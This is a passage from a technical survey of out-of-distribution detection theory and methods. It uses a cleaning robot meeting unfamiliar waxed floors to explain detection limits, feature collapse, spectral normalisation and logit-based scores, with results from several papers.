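The gap also has to be known in advance. Wax can be very thin, so an engineer may have no good reason to choose any particular τ. A smooth density can take the place of the gap. The exact requirement is *Hölder continuity*, which limits how fast the density f can change:

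|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ, for known constants C and γ.

If the density of new inputs is smooth in this sense, it must be low near every familiar input, because it is zero at the input itself. For a single measurement with γ = 1 and C = 2, at most 0.02% of new inputs lie within 0.01 of a given familiar input. The detector can therefore accept small neighbourhoods of training points and miss very few new inputs. But if most wax coats are thin, the density has to rise steeply close to the familiar floors, so C is large and the neighbourhoods must be tiny.

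If the density of familiar inputs is smooth, familiar inputs must be rare near any new one. The detector then accepts only regions that contain many training points, and it flags the few familiar inputs near the edges. Engineers can check this assumption at least roughly against their data, but they have no data on the size of a gap or the smoothness of D_out.

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the familiar region is convex, everything between training points is familiar, so the detector can accept their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains them. This works when each input has one measurement, but it can fail with two. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a disc with 99% of familiar inputs exactly on its edge and 1% inside. The convex hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the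 detector flags almost all the inputs on the edge, however large the sample.

Requiring the familiar distribution to have a density removes this problem, because the edge then has zero probability. The probability can still be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the edge, so no fixed sample size is enough for every scenario. Convexity is also a strange assumption for photographs, since the average of two photographs usually doesn't look like either one.

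Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, such as a wide separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and because benchmarks do not test each algorithm on its worst case. However, a trained network can map even well-separated inputs to the same representation.

Many practical detectors also reduce each input to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 result by Zhang and colleagues about such detectors. If different inputs can share a score, there is nearly always another distribution that produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one. In this other distribution, each score is as frequent as before, but the mix of inputs with that score is different. For example, a detector that scored floors only by average brightness could not distinguish plain floors from patterned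 ones of the same average brightness. The 2025 paper shows that many such distributions can share the same scores, so the scores cannot separate them from one another either.

### A threshold from unlabelled deployment data

After the robot has worked in a building for a while, it has unlabelled photographs of deployment floors, including some waxed ones. These are the first data that contain anything from D_out.

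In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) guarantee a detection rate for new items. Their method needs a clean dataset of familiar items, a mixed dataset in which a known share α of the items are new, and an anomaly detector, a program that gives unusual items higher scores. They were motivated by surveys of freshwater insects, where biologists may know roughly what share of a field sample belongs to species outside the training set.

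Suppose 10% of deployment floors are new. An engineer picks a threshold and finds that 5% of clean floors and 13% of deployment floors score above it. Familiar floors make up 90% of deployment, and 5% of them score above the threshold, which accounts for 4.5 of the 13 percentage points. The other 8.5 points must come from new floors. New floors make up 10 points in total, so the threshold catches 85% of them.

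In general, if F_0, F_a and F_m are the shares of clean, new and mixed items that score at or below a threshold x, then

F_m(x) = (1 − α) F_0(x) + α F_a(x), so F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α) F_0(x)) / α.

F_a(x) is the miss rate. For a target detection rate of 95%, the algorithm chooses the highest threshold with an estimated miss rate of at most 5%, since higher thresholds cause fewer false alarms.

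Dividing by α magnifies any sampling error. If the share of deployment floors above the threshold had come out as 14% instead of 13%, the estimated detection rate would have been 95% instead of 85%. Liu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate falls short of the target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each dataset contains

n > ½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × (1/ε²) × ((2 − α)/α)²

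items. With ε and δ both at 5%, this is about 315,000 items for α = 10% and 35 million for α = 1%.

In simulations, much smaller samples came close to the target of catching 98% of new items. Liu and colleagues generated familiar items with nine normally distributed measurements, and new items with three or four of those measurements shifted. When 1% of the items were new, the method caught 71% of them on average from datasets of 100 and 93% from datasets of 10,000. When 50% were new, it caught 98% from datasets of 10,000.

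The guarantee holds no matter how poor the anomaly detector is, but a poor detector causes more false alarms. On six standard datasets, with a target of 95%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and it was higher still on images. In case B, waxed floors get the same scores as plain dry ones, so a threshold that catches 95% of the waxed floors also flags 95% of the plain dry ones, and the robot hardly moves.

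The engineer also needs a value for α. In the example, an engineer who believed α was 8.5% would calculate a detection rate of 99% when the true rate was 85%. Overestimating α is safer. As long as new items tend to score at least as high as familiar ones, it lowers the threshold and the guarantee still holds. But when Liu and colleagues overestimated α by up to one percentage point, the false-alarm rate rose by between 1 and 34 points, depending on the dataset and the size of the error.

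Finally, later new items have to come from the same D_out as those in the mixed dataset, although their share may change. The guarantee no longer applies if the cleaners switch to a polish with a different sheen. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who could choose new items to avoid detection.

### When familiar inputs shift as well

The subtraction in Liu and colleagues' method assumes that familiar floors score the same in deployment as they do in the clean data. If a change in the weather made 13% of familiar floors score above the threshold, the engineer would see the same 13% even if the building had no new floors.

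*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives a limit from this ambiguity. Suppose that a detector without labels must keep its false-alarm rate at or below f, even if familiar inputs drift. Suppose also that new inputs score exactly like the most unusual share f of familiar ones. The share of deployment inputs with such scores is then α + f(1 − α). But drift alone could have produced the same scores, and in that case every flag would be a false alarm. The detector can therefore flag at most a share f of all inputs, and the share of new inputs that it can guarantee to catch is at most

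f / (α + f(1 − α)).

This is 34% for f = 5% and α = 10%. An engineer who knew that nothing had drifted could catch them all. The paper's method kept a median of 67% of the detections possible with full knowledge, over a range of α values where the mid-range ceiling was 69%.

New categories and drift often occur together. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) describes a Michigan hospital that used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening complication. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the program raised so many alerts that the hospital turned it off. COVID patients were new, but the other patients had changed too, because people without urgent needs stayed away.

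Wald and Saria prove that without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 50% in this setting, even when a perfect detector exists and the algorithm has unlabelled deployment data. They then introduce an assumption called *Scarcity of Unicorns*, which says that anything rare in the old data stays rare among familiar deployment inputs. Formally, for every rule in H that flags at most a share β of the old data, the share it flags of the old data and the share it flags of familiar deployment inputs differ by at most ε_shift/2.

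Wald and Saria's learning method follows from the assumption. Among the rules that flag at most a share β of the old data, it chooses the one that flags the most deployment data. Suppose half the robot's training floors were wet, but it now works in a rainy month when 76% of floors are wet, 19% are plain and dry, and 5% are waxed. A program trained to tell old photographs from new ones would learn, among other things, that wet floors are more common in the new ones. With β = 1%, Wald and Saria's method can't flag wet floors, because that would flag half of the old data, but in case A it can flag the glossy floors.

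With high probability, the rule's error exceeds that of the best detector in H by at most 4ε_shift + 2(β − β*), plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. Here β* is the best detector's false-alarm rate on the old data. Even if ε_shift and β* are zero, β = 1% adds 2 percentage points to this bound. With 100,000 items in each dataset and δ = 1%, for which the theorem holds with 96% probability, sampling error adds almost 2 more, before any allowance for the complexity of H. A rule that never flags anything errs on only 5% of the robot's floors, so the guarantee is of little use here without more data and a smaller β.

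If every familiar deployment input could also have occurred in the old data, the assumption holds with β and ε_shift both zero. With β = 1%, that condition is not enough. For example, a harmless tile pattern found on 0.5% of the old floors could be common in the new building, and the rule may then flag the tiles along with the wax. The same can happen if the old floors lacked the pattern altogether.

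Wald and Saria tested a practical version, CoNoC, on intensive-care records and on gene activity in mouse cells. In each run they hid one diagnosis or cell type from the old data and changed the proportions of the others. The hidden category made up between 0.5% and 6% of the new data. CoNoC had the highest AUROC in 12 of 15 runs on the patient records and 6 of 8 on the cells. It had no advantage over the alternatives when the proportions of the familiar categories stayed the same.

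In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) extend the approach to large neural networks. Their method, CoLOR, uses a shared representation to classify the known categories and detect a new one at the same time. They assume *separability*, meaning that some rule in H separates the new category perfectly and that familiar deployment inputs all lie within the support of the old data. They also show that a weaker assumption suffices when only the proportions of the known classes change, but that under more general shifts no algorithm relying on it can guarantee better than chance performance.

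They then prove, for a simple model, that a *domain discriminator*, a classifier trained to tell training data from deployment data, can do worse than guessing. In the model, familiar items move from one cluster to another, and a few items from a new category appear elsewhere. Each item has more measurements than there are examples, so a linear classifier can fit any labels. The discriminator learns the large shift of the familiar items and memorises the few new ones from their random noise. On fresh data, it ranks shifted familiar items as more novel than new ones. When the new category is rare and its signal is weak compared with the shift, the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and a simplified CoLOR has one above 0.9.

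Experiments on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, are consistent with this. Chaudhari and colleagues used indoor scenes as the known classes and a type of outdoor scene, which made up about 7% of the new data, as the new class. They measured average precision, the share of flagged items that are really new, averaged over thresholds. Random flagging would score about 0.07.

| Average precision on SUN397 | Familiar scenes unchanged | Familiar scenes shifted |
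|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ANNA, an earlier method for images | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On CIFAR100, a set of small images, CoLOR's average precision was 0.33, against 0.24 for the domain discriminator. On Amazon product reviews, where the shift was between positive and negative reviews and the new class was an unknown product category, it was 0.54, against 0.51 for the best alternative. A method built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, scored almost perfectly on CIFAR100. CLIP's training data are not public, so Chaudhari and colleagues could not establish that the "new" classes were new to it.

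## What can a learned representation hide from a monitor?

Many practical detectors take a network's representation φ(x) as input, not the image. If a photograph x′ of a waxed floor and a photograph x of a plain dry floor have φ(x) = φ(x′), every monitor that uses only φ gives them the same score, however different they look, so case A becomes case B for that monitor.

This limits what a proof about representations can establish. If an engineer applies Garov and Chaudhuri's gap rule to representations, the rule catches every new floor whose φ is more than τ from the φ of every training floor. But it misses a waxed floor if the network gives it the same φ as a dry training floor, and the engineer can't check whether this happens without images of waxed floors.

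### The limit on detection

Often the overlap is only partial. Let P₀ be the distribution of φ(x) for familiar floors and P₁ its distribution for new ones. A monitor flags a floor when φ(x) falls in some set A, so its false-alarm rate is P₀(A) and its detection rate is P₁(A). Total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible gap between two such probabilities, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

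A monitor that sometimes flags at random has the same limit, because it averages over such sets. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the bound to software that checks the work of AI agents, where φ consists of counters, assertions and selected variables. The bound covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records.

For example, suppose the only trace of wax in the representation is a "bright patch" feature, which is on for 25% of waxed floors and 5% of familiar ones. The distance is then 0.2. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 5% + 20% = 25% of waxed floors, and flagging every bright patch reaches that limit. If 5% of deployment floors are waxed, only about one in five flagged floors is waxed.

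A monitor cannot always reach this limit. In case B, half the familiar floors are wet, so flagging every dry-looking floor would flag all the waxed floors and half the familiar ones. The distance between the images themselves is therefore 0.5, and at 5% false alarms the limit is 55%. But the monitor can only flag one in ten dry-looking floors at random, which catches 10% of the waxed ones.

The robot can detect that something in the building has changed by observing more floors, but it still can't tell which floors are waxed. Reliably telling apart two distributions at distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, according to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which applies the same bound to detectors of AI-written text. If 5% of floors are waxed and δ is 0.2 for each waxed floor, the distance between the whole building and the training data is 0.01, so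 the robot would need about 10,000 floors to detect the change.

Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so once a layer erases a difference between inputs, later layers cannot restore it. In case A, the distance starts at 1 because no familiar image has the gloss, and it can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

### Why training for a task removes differences

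*Feature collapse* is the mapping of a new kind of input to the same place in the representation as familiar inputs. A network with a single feature shows how it can happen. Let

φ(x) = w₁ × (shine of water) + w₂ × (gloss of wax).

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a change in it would reduce the error. As with the linear model's coefficient for gloss, every value of w₂ fits the training floors equally well, so fitting the data leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Engineers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. If each step shrinks them by one part in 10,000, w₂ falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 100,000 steps, and gloss then has almost no effect on φ.

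A real image network has no separate weight for gloss. Its filters respond to edges and highlights that also occur on other floors, so its representation may retain some information about the gloss. Training can also lead the network to discard features that did vary in the training data, such as tile colour, because ignoring them helps it label floors in colours it has not seen.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the result of this process, known as *neural collapse*, in which a classifier late in training maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point. The points for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions, which for the robot's two labels is a line. The effect concerns familiar inputs, but it leaves few directions in which a new input could stand out. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that adding a penalty to pull each class into a tighter cluster made new inputs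 harder to detect.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of the argument. They treat training as minimising

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where z is the representation, y is the label and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Keeping information about the input has a cost, and keeping information about the label has a benefit. They then divide the input into features that determine the class and independent "domain" features, such as those that make an image an X-ray. If all training images come from one domain, the best representation that still suffices for the labels contains no information about the domain features.

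Ordinary training does not minimise this formula exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. The theorem also doesn't determine where the representation will map an image of a glossy, waxed floor, because a quantity that is constant in training has zero mutual information with every representation, even with the raw image.

### Keeping distances between inputs

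The standard remedy is to require that distances in the representation follow distances between inputs. For constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ and all pairs of inputs,

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′).

This is the two-sided Lipschitz, or *bi-Lipschitz*, condition. The left side rules out collapse, and the right side stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation. If the condition held with a known L₁, a gap of τ between familiar and new images would leave a gap of at least L₁τ between their representations, and the gap rule would again give a guarantee about floors.

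Many networks consist of *residual blocks*, which add a correction to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1, then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖x − x′‖,

and the upper limit is (1 + α) in the same way. These factors multiply from block to block. With twelve blocks and α = 0.5, distances could grow about 130-fold or shrink to 1/4,096 of their original size, so even a valid guarantee may be a weak one.

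Engineers limit α with *spectral normalisation*. At each training step, a program estimates the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector. If this estimate exceeds a chosen coefficient c, the program scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals c.

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) combine this with a new output layer to make SNGP, or spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. A *Gaussian process* makes predictions from an input's similarity to training examples and becomes less certain as that similarity falls. With one noise-free training example at distance r in the representation, the similarity is k = exp(−r²/2) and the variance of the prediction is 1 − k². The variance is 0 at r = 0, 0.63 at r = 1 and almost 1 at r = 3. High variance moves the predicted probabilities towards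 an even split between the labels. Liu and colleagues prove that an even split gives the best worst-case result where the model has no information about the label, much like the robot's coin toss. But if the representation maps a waxed floor to the same point as a plain one, r is 0 and the robot is fully confident.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simpler method, DDU. It trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the training representations. DDU treats an input as suspicious if its representation has low density under every Gaussian.

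Liu and colleagues also tested the two parts of SNGP separately. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the new inputs. They also trained a language model to classify requests to a chatbot, and used requests outside the chatbot's services as the new inputs.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-100 and house numbers | Chatbot requests |
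|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 |

On images, nearly all of the gain came from the output layer. Spectral normalisation, the part meant to prevent collapse, made a clear difference only on text.

Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU, trained on CIFAR-10, distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks, 0.944 for an ordinary network and 0.940 for SNGP in their own runs. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which look much more like the training data, DDU scored 0.913 and the ordinary network 0.894. In another test, familiar digits and new pictures of clothing had overlapping densities in two networks without residual blocks, but not in a residual network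 with spectral normalisation. Because the architecture also changed, this test doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

### Why the condition fails in image networks

The proof for residual blocks requires the representation to have as many dimensions as the input, but the representations in image networks have fewer. Smith, Huang and colleagues prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition. If a smooth network maps 10,000 pixels to 512 features, every image has at least 9,488 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the features unchanged to first order.

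The theorem covers all possible arrays of pixels. Real photographs are a small subset of these, and a network could still preserve the distances between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strict preservation is impossible and aim to preserve distances approximately. However, an image with a new variable may well lie outside the region that the training photographs cover.

The choice of c causes a second problem. Smith and colleagues note that earlier work typically set c between 3 and 6, because values above 1 gave better results. But the lower bound already disappears at c = 1, because the correction g(x) = −x is then allowed and makes h(x) = x + g(x) zero for every input.

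Smith and colleagues look at coarse and fine detail separately to explain why the methods work at all. Networks shrink images, for instance by keeping every second pixel. A row of pixels with values 0, 9, 0, 9 then becomes 0, 0, the same as a row of zeros, while a broad bright area survives. They prove that, under certain conditions, residual blocks preserve the distance between blurred versions of two images. A wide sheen on the floor could therefore reach the representation even if a fine texture did not.

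They checked the main step of this proof on pictures of clothing. It held in every comparison when c was below 1, and in about 85% or more when c was larger. But it also held in about 86% or more without any spectral normalisation, so the normalisation may contribute little. They then searched directly for collapse, using a program that starts from one image and takes random steps, removing from each step the part that would move the representation away from its starting point. It found very different images with nearly the same representation. Filters that blur the image between blocks prevented this for coarse changes, but greatly reduced accuracy.

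Even so, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, still describes spectral normalisation as preventing feature collapse.

### Pixel distance and meaning

Even if a network preserved distances perfectly, a monitor that flags floors by their distance from the original photograph couldn't catch the wax without also flagging slightly stronger lamps. Spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. If wax brightens 100 pixels by 20 grey levels each, the new image is at distance √(100 × 20²) = 200 from the original. If stronger lamps brighten all 10,000 pixels by 5 levels, the distance is √(10,000 × 5²) = 500.

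Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, suspect that this explains a disappointing result. They trained several methods on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation, rotated the test digits, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions. If the distance-based methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularisation should improve this separation. The correlation between regularisation strength and separation was 0.58 for SNGP, but −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for a third distance-based method. It was 0.76 for a method that instead trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input.

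Distance is easier to interpret when there are only a few measurements. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) used 13 tables with 4 to 21 measurements per case and generated the outcomes themselves, so that they could calculate how uncertain a model ought to be. The three best methods, including SNGP, were all Gaussian processes.

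### Newer remedies

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) includes a variant that appends the input to the learned features f(x), giving φ(x) = [f(x), x]. Two representations are then at least as far apart as their inputs, so the lower bound holds with L₁ = 1. The theorem on dimensions no longer applies, because φ(x) has more dimensions than x. This rules out exact collapse in case A but does not solve the problem with the lamps.

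A monitor can also use features from more of the network's layers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* reports better detection from features at several scales. Earlier layers may contain differences that later ones have erased, so adding their features to φ may raise the limit on detection and cannot lower it.

Yang and colleagues add a second network, DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on varied images. They leave it unchanged because further training on one domain could cause the same collapse. DINOv2 first rejects images unlike the task network's training set, and a detector built on the task network then examines the rest. They tested this on datasets including satellite images and tissue samples, and measured the false-alarm rate when a detector catches 95% of new inputs.

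| False-alarm rate at 95% detection, average of ten datasets | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task network only | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2 only | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2, then task network | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The second network almost solved the problem for images from other domains but made no difference for new classes. A waxed floor is still a floor, so it may be closer to the harder case. Yang and colleagues point out that poor detection doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the detector may use it badly. Good detection does prove that it is there. For example, a monitor can catch 95% of new inputs with 2.5% false alarms only if the total variation distance is at least 0.925.

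None of these remedies helps in case B.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Suppose now that nothing collapses because the monitor reads the raw measurements, and that an engineer knows exactly how probable each familiar value is. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that if the monitor flags the floors with the lowest probability density, which floors it flags depends on the units of measurement.

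Suppose the only measurement is brightness x, between 0 and 1, and familiar floors have density p(x) = 2x, so bright floors are more common than dark ones. The share of familiar floors with brightness below x is x², so flagging the 5% with the lowest density means flagging the darkest floors, those with x below √0.05 ≈ 0.22.

Another engineer records z = f(x) instead, where f is increasing, so each z corresponds to exactly one x and no information is lost. Stretching the scale spreads the same floors over a longer interval and lowers their density:

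density of z = p(x) / f′(x).

With z = x², f′(x) = 2x and the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, so all floors are equally typical. A third engineer chooses z = 1 − √(1 − x²), for which f′(x) = x/√(1 − x²). The density is then 2√(1 − x²) = 2(1 − z), which is lowest for the brightest floors.

| Recorded quantity | Density | The 5% of floors with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | The darkest, x < 0.22 |
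| x² | 1 | No answer, since all are equal |
| 1 − √(1 − x²) | 2(1 − z) | The brightest, x > 0.97 |

All three engineers have perfect density models of the same floors. The first two scales are ordinary, since image files commonly store something close to the square root of the light's intensity.

Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any number of measurements. Replacing each measurement with its cumulative probability given the previous ones turns any density that is positive on a convex region into a uniform one. They also show how to give points almost any ranking by density by changing a single coordinate. *Typicality tests*, which flag points whose log-density is far from the average, also fail, because every point in uniform coordinates has exactly the average log-density.

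Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates should not change which things are anomalous. Anyone who rejects this principle on the grounds that some units are more natural than others is making an assumption about what counts as anomalous, and Le Lan and Dinh want engineers to state such assumptions openly.

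The argument assumes that the familiar density is positive everywhere, so it applies to rare inputs, not impossible ones. A region where familiar floors can never fall has zero probability in any coordinates, and in case A a perfect model would flag every waxed floor. But no finite sample is enough to learn such a model without assumptions like those of Garov and Chaudhuri.

Comparing two distributions also avoids the problem. If q is the density of deployment floors, a change of coordinates divides both q and p by f′(x), so the ratio q/p at each floor stays the same. Total variation distance is unaffected for a similar reason. A detector that compares old floors with deployment floors can therefore produce a result that does not depend on the units, but it needs deployment data.

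## What do detectors built on learned features respond to?

A detector reduces the representation in the robot's network, which is a list of numbers, to a single score. Some common scores are the same for a waxed floor as for a plain one, even if the representation includes the gloss of the wax.

### Scores from logits and distances

A classifier's last step is usually simple. It takes the features z₁, …, z_d that make up φ(x) and computes a weighted sum for each class k, called the *logit*. Leaving out a constant, this is

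ℓ_k = w_k1 z₁ + … + w_kd z_d.

The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add to 1:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

Two popular detectors use the classifier's logits. One flags inputs with a low *maximum softmax probability*, the probability of the most likely class. The other flags inputs with a low *maximum logit*. They can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8 and 2 give the same maximum probability as logits of 4 and −2, about 0.998, but the maximum logit is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

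Other detectors ignore the class weights and measure how far z is from the training representations. A *nearest-neighbour* score is the average distance to the k closest ones. The *local outlier factor* divides this by the neighbours' own distances to their neighbours, which allows for some regions being sparser than others. An *isolation forest* makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate z from everything else, since outliers need fewer cuts. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares z with the mean μ_k of each class:

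min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

where the matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, then squaring and adding.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In early comparisons, logits worked better for detection. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as new classes. The AUROC was 0.72 for the maximum logit, 0.51 for an isolation forest and 0.44 for the local outlier factor. The last two scores are no better than guessing, although both methods work well on ordinary tables of measurements.

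Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the maximum logit detects novel objects mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new. On this account, a network learns features that respond to patterns in the known classes. A new object activates fewer of these features, so its logits are smaller.

In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, about 10 features had an activation above 1 for a typical image from those classes, but only about 6 did for an image from a new class. Training pulled the familiar classes outward into separate clusters, while most new images stayed near the centre. New images were therefore surrounded by familiar ones, which may be why the outlier detectors failed.

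A second experiment tested whether the missing activations came from the object or from its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL, a set of photographs with marked object outlines, and on related images from the larger collection ImageNet. They then blurred only the object in each photograph. If a feature's activation changed, it must have depended at least partly on the object. (The outline remained visible, so the test could overlook features that respond only to shape.)

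They sorted the features by whether blurring lowered or raised their activation and by the sign of their weight in the logit. If the hypothesis is right, new objects should have low logits mostly because they fail to activate features that respond to familiar objects and have positive weights. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, these features accounted for 6.2 points of the 7.5-point drop. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, they explained nearly all the variation in the score. The detector missed new objects that activated these features as strongly as familiar objects do.

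Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its class. It did on all five of their datasets, including CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.88 to the distance's 0.60. Later results weaken this evidence. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 16 existing scores in five combinations of network and dataset. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every representation to the same length had an average AUROC of 0.836, against 0.810 for the maximum logit. A nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.815 on one network and 0.448 on another. Distances can evidently work, but their success depends heavily on the network and on how engineers measure them. The blurring experiment does not depend on whether the maximum logit beats distance scores.

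### An elephant with wings

A detector that responds to missing features can overlook added ones. Dietterich's winged elephant still has its trunk and ears, so it counts as an elephant. Suppose a network has one feature each for trunks, ears and wings, and the elephant logit is trunk + ears + 0 × wings. Adding wings then doesn't change the logit.

| | Trunk, ears, wings | Elephant logit | Distance from an ordinary elephant |
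|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Elephant with its ears behind a tree | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Elephant with wings | 4, 4, 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Elephant with wings, if no feature responds to wings | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 0 |

A detector based on the maximum logit flags an elephant partly hidden behind a tree but accepts an elephant with wings. The wings may raise the logit of another class, such as birds, but this cannot lower the maximum. A distance-based detector can respond to the wings, but only if the network learned a feature for them because they helped identify some class in training.

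A waxed floor is like the winged elephant because it has everything a dry floor has, plus a gloss. A detector would more easily flag a floor covered in cardboard, because the familiar tiles are missing.

Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-10 network has 384 features and six logits, so the features can change in at least 378 independent directions without affecting any logit. A detector that computes its score from the logits cannot detect these changes.

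False alarms occur for the opposite reason. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects but not the new ones, the AUROC of the maximum logit on PASCAL fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

The maximum logit also fails when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object, since the familiar one keeps the logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. But the absence of familiar features does not distinguish a new object from background. *NEST* (2026) describes a detector that gives each candidate region of an image a probability of being "not known" and keeps the 100 highest-ranked detections. The median probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, so background crowded out the unknown objects and the detector found 0.52% of them. Ranking the same detections by one minus that probability raised the share to 37.6%.

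Animal vision may have a similar limit. Dietterich and Guyer cite a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats were later almost blind to contours in the other direction.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. An engineer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance score measures whether its features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Either property can be present in an input from the training distribution and absent from an input from a different one.

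Li and colleagues trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs. Dogs share most of the features that separate cats from vehicles, so the network's representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a smaller network trained on cars and trucks, the confidence scores for dogs overlapped with those for trucks.

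To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that receives labelled features of both familiar and new images. No real detector has such labels. They trained oracles for four networks that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using three sets of new images. Even the oracle made errors, especially on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes resemble the familiar ones.

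A non-linear rule or features from earlier layers might reduce the remaining error, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling it irreducible. But Garrepalli had already tried a non-linear oracle on the CIFAR-100 features, and its AUROC was only about 0.8, compared with 0.72 for the maximum logit.

The other source of error is that a distance score counts features unrelated to the novelty. Suppose a representation has 500 independent features with standard deviation 1, and new inputs differ by 3 in one of them. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance adds up all 500 squared deviations, so random variation in the other 499 hides most of the difference, and the AUROC is about 0.58.

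Li and colleagues measured this effect by using both familiar and new images to choose the most useful directions in the representation. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. An engineer therefore cannot choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of novelty the detector will encounter.

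Scores based on the logits have two further problems:

- Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.
- New inputs can get confident labels. Detectors did about as well as guessing on images of striped textures, because the classifiers were as confident about them as about familiar objects.

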